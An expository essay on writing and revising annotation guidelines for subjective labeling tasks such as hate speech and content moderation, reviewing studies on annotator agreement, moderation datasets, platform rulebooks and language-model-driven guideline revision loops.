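Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project team should decide at the start how to handle differences in values. Annotators following a prescriptive guideline apply one stated view, even if they disagree with it. This suits a company that needs software to enforce its content policy. Annotators following a descriptive guideline give their own views, as in a survey, which suits a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful. The researchers warn that a team that chooses neither approach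 gets labels that don't represent people's opinions well or follow one rule consistently.

One experiment tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | What annotators received | Average agreement between pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
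| Prescriptive | A question about whether it met the criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

This is close to the ideal test of a guideline's text because the study used separate groups of newcomers. The detailed guideline made a large difference, but a short definition was no better than asking for personal opinions. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people rely on their own views when the rules give little detail.

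Even with the detailed guideline, two annotators still disagreed on about 6 percent of posts. Röttger and colleagues expect some disagreement to persist because guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Biases can also survive explicit instructions. Röttger and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues, who found racial bias in hate speech labels and reduced it with targeted instructions but couldn't eliminate it.

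### Whether a decree counts as convergence

Suppose the website adds a rule that criticizing something a reader says they did is never a personal attack, however harsh the criticism. Annotators would then label the reply about torturing animals as not a personal attack, including those who still think it demeans the cook.

One can argue that this is real convergence, because the hard-case rate does fall. The website asks annotators whether a comment breaks its rules, and careful readers can now answer that even if they disagree with the rules. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule makes the chosen view visible, so people outside the project can challenge it.

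The opposing argument is that the rule only replaces the annotators' views with its author's. Annotators would have agreed just as much if the author had written the opposite rule, so their agreement is no evidence that the reply is harmless, and the cook may still feel insulted. A developer who trains a classifier on these labels and sells it as a detector of personal attacks would be selling one author's opinion about what an attack is. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single view can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in the choice.

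The first argument seems right about the guideline, and the second about what people can infer from the labels. A decree makes a guideline converge if readers can reliably tell what it requires. But the team should describe its labels as applications of its policy, and it shouldn't cite a high kappa as proof that people agree about what is offensive. Also asking annotators which label they would personally choose would show how much disagreement the rule had overridden.

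The two approaches also give different people control over doubtful cases. Under a prescriptive guideline, the author decides every case the text covers. The annotators decide the rest, unless the project sends those cases to an adjudicator who can make new rules.

Under a descriptive guideline, nobody has to settle a comment's correct label during labeling, but someone still chooses the annotators and someone later turns their answers into a decision. If the website removes every comment that most annotators call an attack, whoever recruits the annotators influences which comments are removed.

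Recruiting a representative group is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite one project that used 641 annotators but labeled only 15 examples. If people are evenly split on whether a comment is an attack, the margin of error in measuring that split is about 10 percentage points with 100 randomly chosen annotators and more than 40 with five.

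The share of annotators who choose a given label stabilizes as a descriptive project adds annotators, but it can stabilize at 50 percent. Rising agreement is therefore not a sign of success for such a project, though the project can still revise its guideline to remove misunderstandings about the question.

### What a project can do at the floor

Once a project has filled the gaps in its guidelines and corrected annotators' slips, it can keep the remaining disagreement in its dataset, as Pastor and Oostdijk chose to do with disagreements about enthymemes. If three of five annotators choose "attack", the dataset records 60 percent, and developers can train a system to predict that proportion. This works well for comments with two readings and for disagreements that come from annotators' values. It requires several annotators per comment, and a lone dissenting label may still be a slip. Plank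 recommends releasing each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, so that other researchers can examine the differences. She also notes that deleting items with low agreement wastes data and can make the trained system worse.

An "unclear" label takes less work, because one annotator can apply it. It suits comments like "Nice one, Einstein", where an attentive annotator can see both meanings. It is much less useful for disputes about values, because people with firm opinions don't find the comment unclear. Annotators also have to agree on when to use it, which was the problem with the "vague" label in MATRES.

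The project can also make a ruling and record the reason. This is the best choice for gaps such as the tea house, and for value disputes when the website has to either remove a comment or leave it up. The project should keep the annotators' original labels so that, if it later reverses the ruling, it can find the comments that divided people and relabel them.

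## Labeling harmful content while the policy and the material change

Platforms often reverse their moderation rulings, and annotator disagreement is only one possible reason. *But Facebook's Not a Country* describes companies that change their rules frequently, sometimes on their own initiative and sometimes under public pressure. A platform that loses an advertiser over insults to politicians might start removing such insults the next day, even if its annotators had always agreed on how to label them.

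Users also change what they write in response to the rules. Once the website removes comments that contain "idiot", some users will write "1d10t" and others "bless your heart". The model with one line and one cutoff assumed that comments spread evenly, but comments written to get around the rules cluster near the cutoff. Suppose 2 percent of comments are attempts to word an insult so that no rule clearly covers it, and half of them succeed. Then 1 percent of comments are hard cases, however many rules the team has written.

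Harmful posts are also rare in most material, which makes it difficult to find enough of them to test a guideline.

### OpenAI's labeling in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI labeled text for its moderation service in 2022. The main categories were sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04 percent included self-harm and 0.017 percent included hateful threats. At those rates, finding 100 examples by random sampling would take about 250,000 prompts for self-harm and nearly 600,000 for hateful threats.

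A guideline can therefore fail completely on a rare category and still have a tiny hard-case rate. If every prompt involving self-harm left careful readers in doubt, along with an equal number of near misses, only 0.08 percent of all prompts would be hard cases. A team that labels rare harms should also report how many hard cases it finds for every 100 violations.

OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous edge cases and items on which outside annotators disagreed with its own auditors. It then made the instructions more concrete, with many examples and clearer definitions for borderline cases. Markov and colleagues say that dividing categories into subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement. For example, a call to kill the members of a group and a claim that they are dishonest get separate labels. OntoNotes raised agreement partly by merging labels. Adding labels apparently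 can help too, although Markov and colleagues give no before-and-after figures.

Audits continued after the instructions had improved. For each category, auditors took ten items that annotators had labeled undesired and ten that the current model rated as probably undesired, and calculated an F1 score against their own labels. In a random sample, almost all the items would have been harmless, and agreement would have looked excellent. Twenty items are enough to expose a badly misunderstood category, but too few to track gradual improvement.

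Markov and colleagues concede that mistakes are unavoidable even with very clear instructions and effective audits. To find them, OpenAI periodically split its training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it label the other half. Auditors checked some of the items where the model and the existing label differed. If more than 30 percent of the existing labels they checked were wrong, annotators relabeled all the flagged items. This is a good way to catch slips, but it's less likely to catch a misreading that most annotators share, since both models would learn it.

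The account gives no count of edge cases per session, so we can't tell whether they became rarer. Even a steady supply of edge cases would be only weak evidence that the guidelines weren't converging, because OpenAI selected much of its data from prompts that its model flagged as suspicious or classified with low confidence. This selection captured up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling.

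### Later changes seen from outside

Developers have published little about how they instruct labelers. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines that raters received. It also describes a shift from models with predefined categories, such as Google's ShieldGemma, to models that read a policy the user supplies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian. A platform that uses a policy-reading model can change a rule without first relabeling a training set, so it has less reason to put off revisions.

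Outsiders can also observe how a developer's systems behave. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that its moderation policy would prioritize "intellectual freedom". In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots every two weeks to repeat the same fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, so new material can't explain any change in the results.

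GPT-5 refused less often than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Without an announcement, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time but don't claim to know the cause. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text, so a change in refusals may be unrelated to harm policy. Readers also can't tell from such a change whether anyone rewrote a labeling instruction.

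### CoPE: one policy in two wordings

CoPE is a small language model that labels content under whatever written policy a user supplies. To train it, Chakrabarti and colleagues needed policies that gave each post one clear label. They refined these policies with a method called binocular labeling.

The team drafted a policy, for example on hate speech, and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labeled the same posts under both versions. The team read only the posts whose labels differed, since a difference could mean that the wording was ambiguous or didn't cover an edge case. The team revised the original accordingly, produced a new rewording and labeled all the posts again.

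Chakrabarti and colleagues stopped once the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. They don't report how many passes any policy needed or how many mismatches each pass left, so readers can't tell whether mismatches were still falling when the process ended.

At an F1 of 0.9, two versions can differ on one post for every five that each marks as violations. If each marks 300 of 1,000 posts, they can differ on 60, or 6 percent of all posts. If each marks only 30, they can differ on six, or 0.6 percent.

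Some mismatches won't be hard cases, because SafetyKit might have misread a clear rule or answered inconsistently. Labeling the posts twice under identical wording would show how often it answers inconsistently. The method will also miss some hard cases, because a faithful rewording has the same gaps as the original. If neither version mentions usernames, SafetyKit could give "Bob_is_a_liar" the same label twice without any rule to support it. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a clear policy as one on which human raters reach an F1 of 0.9, but the refinement ended based on a score that compared SafetyKit's labels under two wordings.

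They also avoided criteria that depend on information outside the post, such as whether a claim is true or what the author intended, which excludes many of the questions that divide moderators. Within these limits, a clear text seems achievable for very different policies. For each of seven kinds of harm, the team refined a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive ones, 35 in all. These policies contradict each other, which suited the researchers because they wanted a model that would apply the written policy instead of its own definition of harm.

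The finished model had an F1 of 0.90 on toxicity, which the team defined narrowly as incivility toward other participants in a conversation, but only 0.73 on harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues couldn't say whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject caused the difference.

### ModerationBench: four samples and four answers

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, publish the counts that CoPE lacks, though only for one pass. They built ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labeled 100 posts as a pilot, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for edge cases. They then independently labeled four samples of 1,000 posts each:

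- Random posts came from the stream of everything people published on Bluesky.
- Moderated posts already had a label from Bluesky's moderation service, in equal numbers for nine kinds of harm.
- Near-moderated posts had no such label but closely resembled the moderated ones. The researchers found them by searching 40 million posts.
- Safe posts came from verified organizations, such as news media and universities.

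The kappas in this table are estimates based on the published counts and the assumption that each annotator marked about as many posts unsafe as were unsafe in the final labels.

| Sample | Unsafe posts | Disagreements | Disagreements per 100 unsafe posts | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31 (3.1%) | 115 | 0.41 |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 120 (12.0%) | 35 | 0.73 |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 163 (16.3%) | 19 | 0.40 |
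| Safe | 0% | 0 | – | – |
| All 4,000 | 30.3% | 314 (7.9%) | 26 | 0.81 |

Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for their annotations. The estimate for all 4,000 posts is almost identical, which suggests that their counts refer to the choice between safe and unsafe.

The same two annotators disagreed on between 0 and 16 percent of posts, depending on the sample. The samples also rank differently depending on the measure of agreement. The near-moderated sample had about four times as many disagreements as the random one but a much higher kappa, because it contained far more violations on which the annotators could agree. In the random sample, they disagreed about more posts than they finally judged unsafe. The reported 0.813 is for an equal mixture of four samples, a mixture no moderator would encounter in practice.

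The random sample is the best evidence for the hard-case rate. The two annotators disagreed on 31 of its 1,000 posts, so the true rate of disagreement was probably between 2 and 4 percent. They resolved 21 of the disagreements through discussion, which led to further refinements of the guideline, and a third annotator decided the other ten. Some of the 21 may have been slips, and others may have come from gaps in the guideline that the two agreed how to fill. If the ten left unresolved by discussion were all hard cases, hard cases made up between 1 and 3 percent of random posts, plus any on which both annotators happened to guess the same way. The two annotators had written the rules, so newcomers might have found more posts doubtful.

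The researchers used the refined guideline for the other three samples. The later counts of 120 and 163 don't mean that the refinement failed, since those posts were much closer to the boundary. To test the refinement, the researchers could label another 1,000 random posts, which would be just enough to detect a halving of disagreement.

Most disagreements involved rude, intolerant or threatening posts. Bluesky automates its labels for nudity and gore but relies on human moderators for these three categories. Some of the doubt may have arisen because the annotators saw each post without the surrounding conversation.

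Majumdar and colleagues also examined moderated posts that two language models labeled differently. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and could choose both or neither. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27. When one model labeled a post rude and the other called it safe, the justification for "rude" tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and the justification for "safe" tended to cite an exception to it. Exceptions settle how to label some posts, but they also give readers of the policy two rules to choose between.

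### Whether platforms' rulebooks settle down

Large platforms have revised their rules for much longer than any annotation project has. In *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) examined the people, rules and processes behind the platforms' decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Authoritarian Constitutionalism in Facebookland* reports that Klonick studied internal Facebook documents, interviewed employees, and showed that platforms had created intricate rules about offensive material.

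Chakrabarti and colleagues explain why such rules tend to grow. Platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, because thousands of people have to reach consistent decisions. Policy writers therefore aim for "black and white codes" and try to cover an ever-growing number of edge cases. They often add instructions on when to pass a post to someone with more time.

Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy, of which 21,288 were details of enforcement. TikTok's policy had 10,643 words, X's 9,412 and Bluesky's 3,014. Bluesky's figure is less comparable because the rules for its human moderators aren't public, and the researchers reconstructed part of the policy from other documents.

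The extra detail does help readers who have only the text. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to the short label descriptions they gave language models, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25 percent. But when two models had to cite the rules behind their decisions on the moderated posts, about 40 percent of Bluesky's 177 rules were cited by neither. Some of those rules cover matters outside the sample, and others may be too narrow to apply often.

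Word counts from a single date can't show whether revision is slowing. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) compiled the standards of 13 platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and called the result a snapshot because the standards were continually changing. The platforms were clearly still editing these well-established rulebooks, though perhaps less often than before. Published yearly counts that would settle this are hard to find.

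A complete log of public changes would also leave out most of the relevant text, since companies keep their detailed rules secret. And the number of logged changes would rise when a platform introduced something new, such as live video, even if the rules for everything else had stopped changing.

### Separating clarifications from changes of policy

To study convergence from a change log, a researcher has to distinguish edits that clarify the guidelines from edits that change the policy. One test is to have careful readers label some affected posts using the old version. If they are unsure which label applies, the edit is a clarification. If they agree on a label but the new version requires a different one, the edit is a policy change.

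The website clarifies its policy when it rules that usernames count as part of a comment, but it changes the policy when it permits insults to politicians, because everyone knew that the old rule prohibited insulting politicians who used the site.

Many edits do both. In this invented example, the team applies the old and new versions to 1,000 comments after permitting insults to politicians.

| Old version | New version | Comments |
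|---|---|---|
| In doubt | Clear | 12 |
| In doubt | In doubt | 18 |
| Clear | Clear, with the opposite label | 40 |
| Clear | In doubt | 9 |
| Clear | Clear, with the same label | 921 |

The revision overturned 40 clear labels but reduced hard cases only from 30 to 27. Nine comments became doubtful because the new rule was itself unclear, for example about whether a candidate for a school board is a politician.

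If the website changes its policy every few months, the hard-case rate can keep rising and falling even if clarification is working. The team can check by comparing the rates just before each policy change. If those rates keep falling or stay near zero, the guideline settles whenever the policy stays the same for long enough.

### Storing decided cases

A platform can also handle doubtful posts by storing past decisions and comparing new posts with them, much as courts use precedents. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A language model first reduces each post to its main claim, its topic, its style of expression and the phrases most likely to break a rule. The system then finds the 16 most similar decided cases. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar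 enough, a human moderator reviews the post.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. Nobody has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then simulated a policy change with four exemptions. One covered sadness or frustration without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship, and another covered factual statements about one person that didn't generalize to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20 percent.

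In the table, precision is the share of posts given a label that should have it, and recall is the share of posts that should have a label and receive it. Both are averages over the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision and recall before | Precision and recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that consults stored examples | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
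| A model trained on labeled posts | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

CaseLaw handled the change far better than the alternatives, though Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the other models on the new labels. The averages also hide a decline on high-risk posts, where mistakes matter most. CaseLaw missed about 10 percent of these posts before the change and about 16 percent afterward.

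The experiment also left out the hardest part of a policy change, which is identifying the cases that need new labels. Moderators had already labeled every post under both policies, so the researchers knew which cases to update. If the changes fell evenly across the collection, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. On a working platform, moderators would have to search for those cases and would miss some. They would also need written exemptions to decide each one, and the terms "factual" and "generalize" have doubtful cases of their own. A library stores the results of applying a guideline, so the platform would still need a guideline.

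The F1 score rose with the size of the library, from 64.0 percent with 1,000 cases to 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. At the average rate over this range, halving the gap to a perfect score would take about 25 times as many cases. This resembles the slow decline in the models where doubtful posts differ in several ways at once. But the last doubling closed a quarter of the remaining gap, faster than the average, so the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. The score also depended on variety, dropping to 69.5 percent when near-duplicates made up three quarters of a 40,000-case library.

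Majumdar and colleagues compared rules with examples for labeling Bluesky posts and found little difference for the best model, whose F1 was 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each harm. Using the past violations most similar to each new post as examples worked much worse because the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. The likely cause is that nearly all the examples were violations, and the few safe ones came from organizations' accounts. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem when one label outnumbered another by eight to one, which lowered F1 from 83.8 to 69.3 percent. A useful set of examples therefore needs harmless posts that resemble attacks, such as "that figure is a lie", as well as actual attacks.

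CaseLaw's rule for sending posts to human moderators could also provide the long-term record that annotation research lacks. A platform could log the share of posts that match no stored case each month to see whether unfamiliar posts were becoming rarer, and how much each change in users' behavior reversed that trend. The log would miss posts that closely resemble an old case but deserve a different label, so moderators would also have to check a random sample of automatic decisions. Lu and colleagues define a measure of how many posts the system can decide without referral, but report no value for it.

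## Revision loops run with language models

Human teams rarely report more than six rounds, because every round takes several people's time and usually a meeting. A language model can label the same material in minutes. Chen and colleagues spent $5 to $8 on each run of about ten versions. Researchers who use models as annotators can therefore run more rounds and repeat the whole process to check whether the first result was luck.

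In a revision loop, one or more models label a batch of items using the current guideline. A program collects the items the models got wrong or labeled differently. Another model, or a person, reads those items and rewrites the guideline, and the models label the batch again. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when a score stops rising.

Suppose models label 200 comments that the website's team has already labeled by hand. The program finds that the models mislabeled several quoted insults as attacks, so the revising model adds an exception for quotations to the guidelines. Without the team's labels, known as gold labels, the program could only find comments on which the models disagree and could not determine which model was right.

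### Ten rounds, repeated five times

*Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* replicates its loop more than the other studies do. It uses LOGOS, the system that builds codebooks of topics, on five collections of text, including interviews with families affected by heart disease and Reddit posts about stress. The researchers ran the loop five times on each collection, with up to ten rounds per run. In every round, a model read a sample of passages and proposed changes to the codes. It then coded passages set aside for testing, using only the existing codes.

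The researchers scored each codebook on the average of five measures, such as the share of its codes that the model used on the test passages. Most gains came within two to four rounds and the scores then levelled off, although on two collections they kept rising through the tenth round. The best codebook scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the first on four collections and less than 0.01 higher on the fifth.

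A run also stopped early if two successive codebooks had a Jaccard overlap above 0.95. With 100 codes, the loop would stop once a round replaced two codes or fewer, since replacing two gives an overlap of 98/102, or 0.96, and replacing three gives 97/103, or 0.94. Like any count of edits, this criterion can't show whether the codebook is finished or the revising model failed to detect what is missing.

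The size of the gains is less certain than the replication suggests, because the researchers picked the best codebook in each run using the same score that measured the gains. If ten equally good codebooks had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still beat the first by about 0.05 on average. Repeating the run five times doesn't remove this advantage, since the best codebook can never score below the first. The plateau is better supported because it appears in the average score for each round.

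The measure closest to the hard-case rate is coverage, a model's rating of how completely the codes captured a test passage. It rose from a range of 0.49–0.69 to 0.66–0.76, which suggests that fewer passages lacked a suitable code. But models from the same family wrote the codes and rated their coverage, and the paper calls coverage stable in one place and one of the most consistent improvements in another.

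### Later versions that got worse

Chen and colleagues had software agents revise instructions for labeling 80 tutoring sessions, using sessions for which human coders had already agreed on labels. One agent, Codex, reached a kappa of 0.93 with its seventh version. The researchers let it continue, and the next three versions scored 0.92, 0.93 and 0.91. The tenth version lowered kappa on one of the three questions, how students respond to guidance, from 0.83 to 0.75.

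A version can also score badly for reasons unrelated to its rules. In another run, Codex shortened the instructions to save money. The labeling model then returned usable answers for only seven of the 80 sessions, and kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.60. Codex restored the important parts, and kappa recovered.

Chen and colleagues suggest that further revision is unlikely to help once two rounds in a row raise kappa by less than 0.02. If the overall kappa pools three labels for each of 80 sessions, a change of 0.02 corresponds to only about three of the 240 labels, so chance could easily trigger the rule or delay it.

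The rule would have stopped Codex at version 9 without losing anything. In the researchers' first experiment, though, a strict stopping rule might have ended the loop before the most useful discovery, which came in version 8. Overall kappa rose only from 0.77 to 0.78 over 21 versions. Human coders had been treating "I don't know" and "I'm stuck" as signs that a student was still engaged, while under the written instructions they could count as frustration. The coders had applied this convention consistently without writing it down. Once the agent added it to the instructions, kappa on how students respond to guidance rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

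### Fitting the guideline to the cases that shaped it

Suppose two comments in the website's batch mention Einstein, both sarcastically. A revising model adds the rule "a comment that mentions Einstein is an attack", and the models now label both correctly. In the next batch, the rule mislabels comments that mention Einstein in a discussion of physics. The revising model has overfitted the rule to the two comments that prompted it, so the rule doesn't hold for the website's comments in general.

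Chen and colleagues measured overfitting by dividing their 80 sessions into four groups of 20. The agents revised the instructions using three groups and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each group had been the test group.

| Agent | Kappa when revised and scored on the same 80 sessions | Average kappa on unseen sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Claude Code | 0.91 | 0.76 |
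| Gemini | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The starting instructions scored about 0.70, so between a tenth and a third of the apparent improvement carried over to new sessions. Even this estimate is uncertain because Codex's four test scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.88. The human coders' overall kappa was 0.89. The researchers describe 0.78 as matching human reliability, but 0.78 was the coders' kappa on students' intent alone.

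Human teams overfit too, as SILICON's research assistants did to the business proposals they had discussed. A language model loop makes overfitting worse because it can test ten versions on the same items in an afternoon.

A fresh sample can reveal overfitting only until the team uses it to make a decision. If the team tests ten versions of the guidelines on the same 200 new comments and keeps the best, it has fitted its choice to those comments. It therefore needs one sample for finding problems, a second for choosing between versions, and a third that it leaves untouched until the end.

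### Guidelines written for people and revised for models

Some of these studies start from guidelines that human annotators have already used. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) used the guidelines for the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of medical abstracts in which people marked disease names and sorted them into four categories. GPT-4o labeled five sample documents, then analyzed its errors and revised the guidelines.

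When a match required exact boundaries and the correct category, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.36 with a short instruction and 0.46 with the original guidelines. It rose to 0.50 after the model revised the guidelines and to 0.58 when a human expert revised them instead, using the model's error report.

The expert's revision raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.51 on disease names that modify another noun, as in "cancer patients", but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.07 on composite names such as "breast and ovarian cancer", a rare category. When scoring ignored categories and required boundaries only to overlap, F1 was 0.78 both before and after the revision. The new text hardly changed how well GPT-4o found diseases, and mainly helped it follow the project's conventions for categories and boundaries.

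Good general knowledge isn't always enough to infer such conventions. The annotators marked "adenomatous polyposis coli" as a disease because a medical vocabulary lists it as one. But the term is better known as the name of a gene, and GPT-4o tended to skip it. Kim and colleagues think that experts relabeling the corpus today would probably call it a gene.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* extends this work to three corpora and three model families. Each loop revised the guideline using ten documents, and the researchers tested the result on 100 others. In every round, a program picked the most common type of error. A model explained the error, turned the explanation into a rule with conditions and exceptions, and added the rule to the guideline. The loop stopped when F1 on the ten documents reached 0.9 or a revision failed to raise it.

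The table gives F1 on the 100 test documents with the original and refined guidelines, followed by the number of rounds.

| Corpus | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.73 → 0.76 (3) | 0.62 → 0.65 (5) | 0.55 → 0.56 (2) |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.85 → 0.86 (1) | 0.76 → 0.77 (1) | 0.64 → 0.65 (1) |
| BioRED (genes, diseases and other entities) | 0.76 → 0.82 (2) | 0.67 → 0.69 (1) | 0.53 → 0.54 (1) |

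All nine scores rose, mostly by 0.01 to 0.03, though the three gains for DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. These are scores before and after the whole loop, and neither biomedical study gives a test score for each round.

The 2026 study follows one set of errors through the rounds. GPT-5 had missed seven mentions of general classes of disease, often in lists of symptoms. A new rule reduced these misses to one and also fixed five errors of a different kind. But the rule also led the model to mark "copper accumulation" as a disease, a mistake it had not made before.

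Five of the nine loops ended after a single round, but the guidelines may still have had room to improve. Ten NCBI documents contain only about 80 disease mentions, so one or two mentions could decide whether a loop continued. The researchers recommend a stopping rule that is less sensitive to noise.

### What it means when a loop stops improving

Suppose the website's models match the gold labels on 85 of 100 comments, round after round. The other 15 comments might all be hard cases. But the models might also be failing to follow clear rules, the gold labels might contain mistakes, or the revising model might be unable to work out the missing rule. In the last three cases, agreement would stop improving even if the guideline were clear to every careful reader.

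The biomedical scores depended heavily on the model. With the same original NCBI guideline and the same 100 documents, GPT-5 scored 0.73, Gemini 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.55. Ambiguous mentions can't explain these differences, because the text is equally ambiguous for every model. Human annotators of this corpus agreed at about 0.87, so trained people could settle many mentions that the models got wrong.

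Chen and colleagues sorted the errors that remained in their loop. In 38 percent, the session was ambiguous and the human coders had disagreed about it too. Another 27 percent involved phrases such as "I don't understand", whose meaning depended on earlier messages. In 22 percent, the student's aim changed during the session. The remaining 13 percent involved patterns that appeared only once or twice.

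The first group probably consists mostly of hard cases. A convention could settle the third, for example by having annotators label the student's final aim. So even among the errors left after many revisions, well under half were clearly cases on which people disagreed, and some of the rest needed a better rule or a more accurate annotator.

### Six months of revision and three hours of explanation

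*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared revision loops with ordinary expert revision. Two experienced mathematics teachers, both with doctorates in the learning sciences, labeled what tutors do in online lessons. Their codebook had 29 labels, such as giving a hint or restating what the student said, and they left any other remark unlabeled. They had an early version by January 2026. Each week until July, they labeled remarks separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. This produced a final codebook and 4,032 agreed labels. Each expert estimated that the project took about 300 hours.

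The researchers then returned to the early codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. For each remark, the researchers measured disagreement as

D = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

where p_c is the share of the six models that chose label c. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. It is 0.39 if they split three to three, and 0.61 if they split into three pairs.

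The experts helped to revise the early codebook in three ways, each covering 12 labels chosen to span different levels of disagreement:

- **Checking.** GPT-5.6 Sol drafted revisions based on the disputed remarks, and the experts accepted, edited or rejected them. This took each expert 53 minutes on average.
- **Answering questions.** The model wrote six questions about each label, for example about where it ends and a neighboring label begins. The experts wrote 72 answers in all, taking about three hours each.
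- **Labeling with reasons.** The experts labeled 120 disputed remarks without seeing the models' choices and explained every decision, which also took nearly three hours each. The model then rewrote 24 entries, with instructions to take new rules only from the experts' reasons.

Finally, the six models labeled the 4,032 remarks under each codebook, and the researchers combined their answers and compared them with the experts' labels.

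| Codebook | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Early version, revised by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, checked by experts | 52.0% and 53.7% in two versions |
| Revised from answers to questions | 55.2% to 60.5% in four versions |
| Revised from labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| Final version after six months | 57.8% |

Six months of revision raised the match by 4.4 percentage points, and the labels with reasons raised it by 11.5 points. The difference was greatest on the ten labels that models had disagreed on most. F1 on those was 0.30 with the early version, 0.43 with the final version and 0.57 with the version based on reasons.

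### Unwritten rules or unsuitable wording

One explanation for this result is that after six months, the experts still had not written down much of the standard they were applying. Their feedback supports this. Although they had already finished and reviewed the final codebook, both gave the questions the highest possible rating for helping them notice distinctions they hadn't considered before, and one was "amazed at how deeply the questions made me think". Some rules were apparently missing because the experts had not yet decided them, as one would expect from Hart's argument.

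The other explanation is that models need different wording from people. The experts wrote the final codebook for human readers, mainly themselves. Kim and colleagues argue that human annotators absorb corrections during training, whereas a model has only the written codebook. A sentence that reminds an expert of a long discussion may be of little use to a model that has no record of it.

The improvement depended on what the experts contributed, and wording is unlikely to explain all of it. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised all the entries without the experts' help, its version also had a model's wording and plenty of examples, but did no better than the early version.

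However, nobody asked a model to reword the final codebook, which already contained six months of the experts' decisions. If a rewording that added no rules raised the model's match with the experts from 57.8 percent to about 65 percent, the problem would have been the wording. If it made no difference, the experts' reasons must have contained something the final codebook lacked. The researchers could also give both codebooks to teachers who had not worked on the project, much as the peer-review project tested its guidelines on newcomers. If the teachers also matched the experts better with the version based on the experts' reasons, the final codebook would be missing rules that people need too.

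Two other possible explanations, a change in the experts' standard and overfitting, don't fit well. If the standard changed between January and July, a codebook written to the July standard would lose points on older remarks, because the experts never updated labels they had agreed on. But the version based on the experts' reasons should lose points too, since they gave those reasons after July. Overfitting should have favored the final codebook, because the experts wrote it while labeling the same remarks used in the test.

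The comparison also doesn't show that three hours of explanation can replace six months of revision, because the experts drew on what they had learned during those months. They labeled with reasons last, after the other two tasks had made them think about the codebook again. The study covers one project and two experts, and He and colleagues warn that other projects may differ.

The final codebook probably omitted or poorly expressed much of the experts' standard, and wording accounts for an unknown part of the gap. The rate of hard cases is still unknown. While developing the early codebook, the two experts disagreed on 336 of 825 remarks (41 percent) before discussing them. The paper doesn't report a matching figure for July, so we can't tell whether six months of revision made such disagreements rarer.

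### Revising without gold labels

He and colleagues also tried to improve the early codebook without the experts. They adapted two published methods that revise a model's instructions automatically, and treated labels as correct when the models agreed on them. On a separate set of 586 remarks, labels produced with the early codebook matched the experts' labels 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 and 48.7 percent for the two revised versions. Revising from the models' disagreements alone gave 51.5 percent. He and colleagues don't claim that every automatic method would fail.

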